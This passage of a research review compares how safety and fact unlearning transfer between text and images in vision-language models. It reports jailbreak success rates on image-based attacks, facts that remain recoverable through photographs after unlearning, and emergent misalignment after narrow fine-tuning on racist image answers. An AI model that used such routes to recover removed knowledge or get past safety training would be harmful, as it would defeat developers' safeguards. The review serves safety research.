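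−0.5 × (loss on the harmful answer) + (loss on a refusal) + (change in responses to normal questions)

The loss on an answer is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. The minus sign therefore makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second term makes a refusal more likely. The table shows the percentage of answers before and after this training that the classifier Llama Guard labelled unsafe.

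| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text requests | 16.2 → 6.0 | 12.2 → 5.9 |
| Jailbreak in Pieces (with images) | 75.7 → 7.5 | 54.9 → 2.1 |
| miniJailbreakV (with images) | 37.5 → 1.8 | 40.7 → 1.6 |

The models' accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that unlearning with images offers no added benefit and takes about six times as long. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modality, though. The multimodal unlearning used FigStep, a small set of pictures containing written requests, and left 28.5% and 21.0% of LLaVA-1.5's answers unsafe on the two image tests. After ordinary safety training on a broader image dataset, the same model's figures were 7.9% and 6.8%. As the researchers also suggest, the range of harmful examples therefore probably mattered more than whether they included pictures.

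Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, applied the same kind of training in both directions to three older models. After the models underwent unlearning in text, Llama Guard judged fewer than 0.5% of their answers to FigStep pictures unsafe. These pictures contain written words, so the result is weak evidence about photographs of dangerous things. The protection was fragile even for written words. On 90 new pictures of text in 11 styles, Llama Guard judged 16–39% of answers unsafe, depending on the model.

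After unlearning from images, the researchers tested the models on 72 written requests about the same subjects.

| Model | How images reach the backbone | Unsafe answers to text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | simple adapter | 36.1% → 13.9% |
| IDEFICS | extra attention layers throughout | 31.9% → 9.7% |
| InstructBLIP | compression into 32 vectors | 15.3% → 2.8% |

These figures are probably too low, because human raters found that Llama Guard missed 74% of unsafe answers after unlearning. The same problem affects the researchers' remedy, CrossInf, which restricts training to the parts of the backbone that most influence the other modality. In LLaVA-1.5, it reduced unsafe answers to text from 13.9% to 1.4%, but the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 40.3% to 43.1%. Balaji and colleagues say that many of the answers without a refusal phrase were broken or repetitive,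 not harmful.

Their other tests help explain why unlearning can cross modalities. Image unlearning had no effect on text when they trained only the vision encoder or only the part that connects it to the language model, but it did carry over when they trained only the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, text unlearning cut the success rate of image attacks from 86% to 1%, yet the model's activations for harmful pictures barely changed (CKA 0.95). The training therefore seems to have changed how the model responds to harmful inputs much more than how it represents them. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself remains.

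### Facts removed through text and recalled from images

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, asked models for facts instead of harmful answers to test whether knowledge remains. They chose 250 people, places, films and other things that the models could already identify from both a name and a picture. For each fact they wrote two questions with the same answer, one that named the subject and one that showed a picture of it. For example, a model might have to say where Taylor Swift was born in one version, and where the person in the image was born in the other. They used different pictures for training and testing.

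They unlearned the facts with four methods. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) make the true answer less likely, direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model prefer a false one, and refusal training teaches it to reply "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B after training on text alone. "Related" means similar subjects that the model was supposed to remember.

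| Method | Target, named | Related, named | Target, pictured | Related, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 85.1 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 63.2 | 74.2 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 72.9 |
| NPO | 49.8 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| Refusal training | 52.9 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 71.7 |

NPO removed about 41% of the model's accuracy on named targets but only 14% on pictured ones. Even the 14% overstates the transfer, because accuracy on picture questions fell by about as much for related subjects (11.9 points) as for targets (11.6 points). That looks like general damage rather than forgetting of the chosen facts. The same is roughly true of DPO and refusal training, while gradient ascent damaged the related subjects more than the targets. Training that updates fewer parameters did produce some specific forgetting with three of the methods, but only by one to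 three points.

Unlearning from pictures carried over better to questions that named the person. NPO cut accuracy on pictured targets from 82.6% to 45.2% and on named targets from 85.1% to 62.9%. Accuracy on related subjects fell 12.5 points when they were named, so about 10 of the 22 points lost on named targets were specific to those targets. Unlearning from pictures may carry over better because answering a question about a photograph requires identifying the person and then recalling the fact. Training on photographs can change the recall step, which named questions also use. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, showed the same asymmetry.

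Balaji and colleagues found the opposite, that text unlearning carried over better than image unlearning. This may be because their main image test used pictures of words. The two studies also tried to remove different things.

### Why suppressing an answer can work when erasing a fact does not

After full training on text with DPO, Qwen3-VL-8B replied "I do not know" when asked for Taylor Swift's birthplace in a question that named her, but still answered "West Reading" when shown her picture. The model still had the fact, and training had mainly blocked access to it through her name.

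A simple calculation shows how blocking access can work well for harmful answers and badly for facts. Suppose a model gives an answer whenever its score is above 0, and a singer's birthplace scores 4 when the question names her and 3 when it shows her photograph. Training the model to withhold the answer when she is named lowers the score by 5 times the overlap between the new question's activations and those of the training questions. A reworded question that still names her overlaps almost completely, so the score falls to about 4 − 5 = −1 and the model doesn't answer. A question with her photograph overlaps by only 0.3, so the score falls to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the model still answers.

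Training against harmful answers uses requests on many subjects, so the change it makes is likely to depend less on particular words and more on what harmful requests have in common. If a harmful picture had an overlap of 0.8 with those requests, an answer that scored 3 would fall to −1, and the model would stop giving it. The model could still have the knowledge in both cases.

The refusal-training results suggest that transfer depends on how specific the training is. Liu and colleagues taught the model a standard reply, much as Chakraborty and colleagues did, but the reply still transferred poorly. Training a response instead of removing information is therefore not enough. The model also has to connect the new input with those it learned the response for, which is harder for a particular face than for a broad category such as weapons.

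*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this kind of selective blocking for images. When the model saw the target's picture, its edit reduced leakage of the target information by 85%, from a starting rate of about 50%. Leakage started at 23% with a mismatched picture and 16% with a blank one, and the edit reduced it by only about 15%. This smaller reduction was intentional because the edit aimed to break the link between a picture and a fact, but it would be inadequate for a developer who needs to remove the fact itself.

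The modality in which a model learned a fact may also affect how unlearning carries over. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning a fact in the modality where the model learned it had similar effects in both modalities, while unlearning it in the other modality had uneven effects. Models have probably learned about famous people from both text and captioned photographs, which would give them more than one way to recall the same fact.

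*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) had already reported incomplete removal across modalities. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) criticises that benchmark and others for using invented profiles that researchers must first teach to the model. Liu and colleagues avoided this by testing facts the models already knew. *MemLeak* (2026) reports that, on the earlier UnLOK-VQA benchmark, multimodal attacks recovered deleted information 45.5% of the time, compared with 39% for text-only attacks.

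### Harmful behaviour learned from images

Bad behaviour can also spread between modalities. In emergent misalignment, a model trained further on harmful examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They then tested it on 250 general questions about everyday photographs and 150 general questions in text. They collected three answers to each question, used another model to score them for misalignment from 0 to 100, and kept the worst.

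Training changed the model through small added matrices, whose size depends on a number called the rank. At rank 8, the average score was 39.1 on questions with images and 1.2 on text, the latter close to the level of a model without this training. At rank 128, the scores were 70.7 and 41.2. So harmful behaviour learned from images reached text only when the training could make larger changes. Text questions don't pass through the vision components, so their higher scores must come from changes in the backbone.

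The two sets of questions differ in more than modality. Many everyday photographs show people, which makes them closer to the training data than general text questions are. A fairer test would ask the same questions once with pictures and once with captions. Gulati and Raval trained only on image-text pairs, so their results don't show whether the effects of harmful text training spread to images. No study seems to have tested whether misalignment spreads to or from audio.

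The size of the effect is also uncertain because emergent misalignment is hard to measure even in text. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways, and they warn that these rates depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for answer length, the rapid recovery that others had reported largely disappeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly among those above 200 billion parameters. A strong effect in a 4-billion-parameter model is therefore surprising and needs replication.

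### Checking a false statement against a picture

Honesty has had less direct testing across modalities. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested a related ability, whether a model corrects a false statement in its own reasoning. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a true, false or neutral sentence about something visible in a picture. In a matched version, they replaced the picture with text that stated the same fact. This design separates difficulty in using visual evidence from a general tendency to rely on earlier reasoning. The paper concludes that multimodal reasoning models rely more on what they wrote than on what they see. A model that called a real gun a toy early in its reasoning might therefore give dangerous advice even though the gun is clearly visible in the picture.
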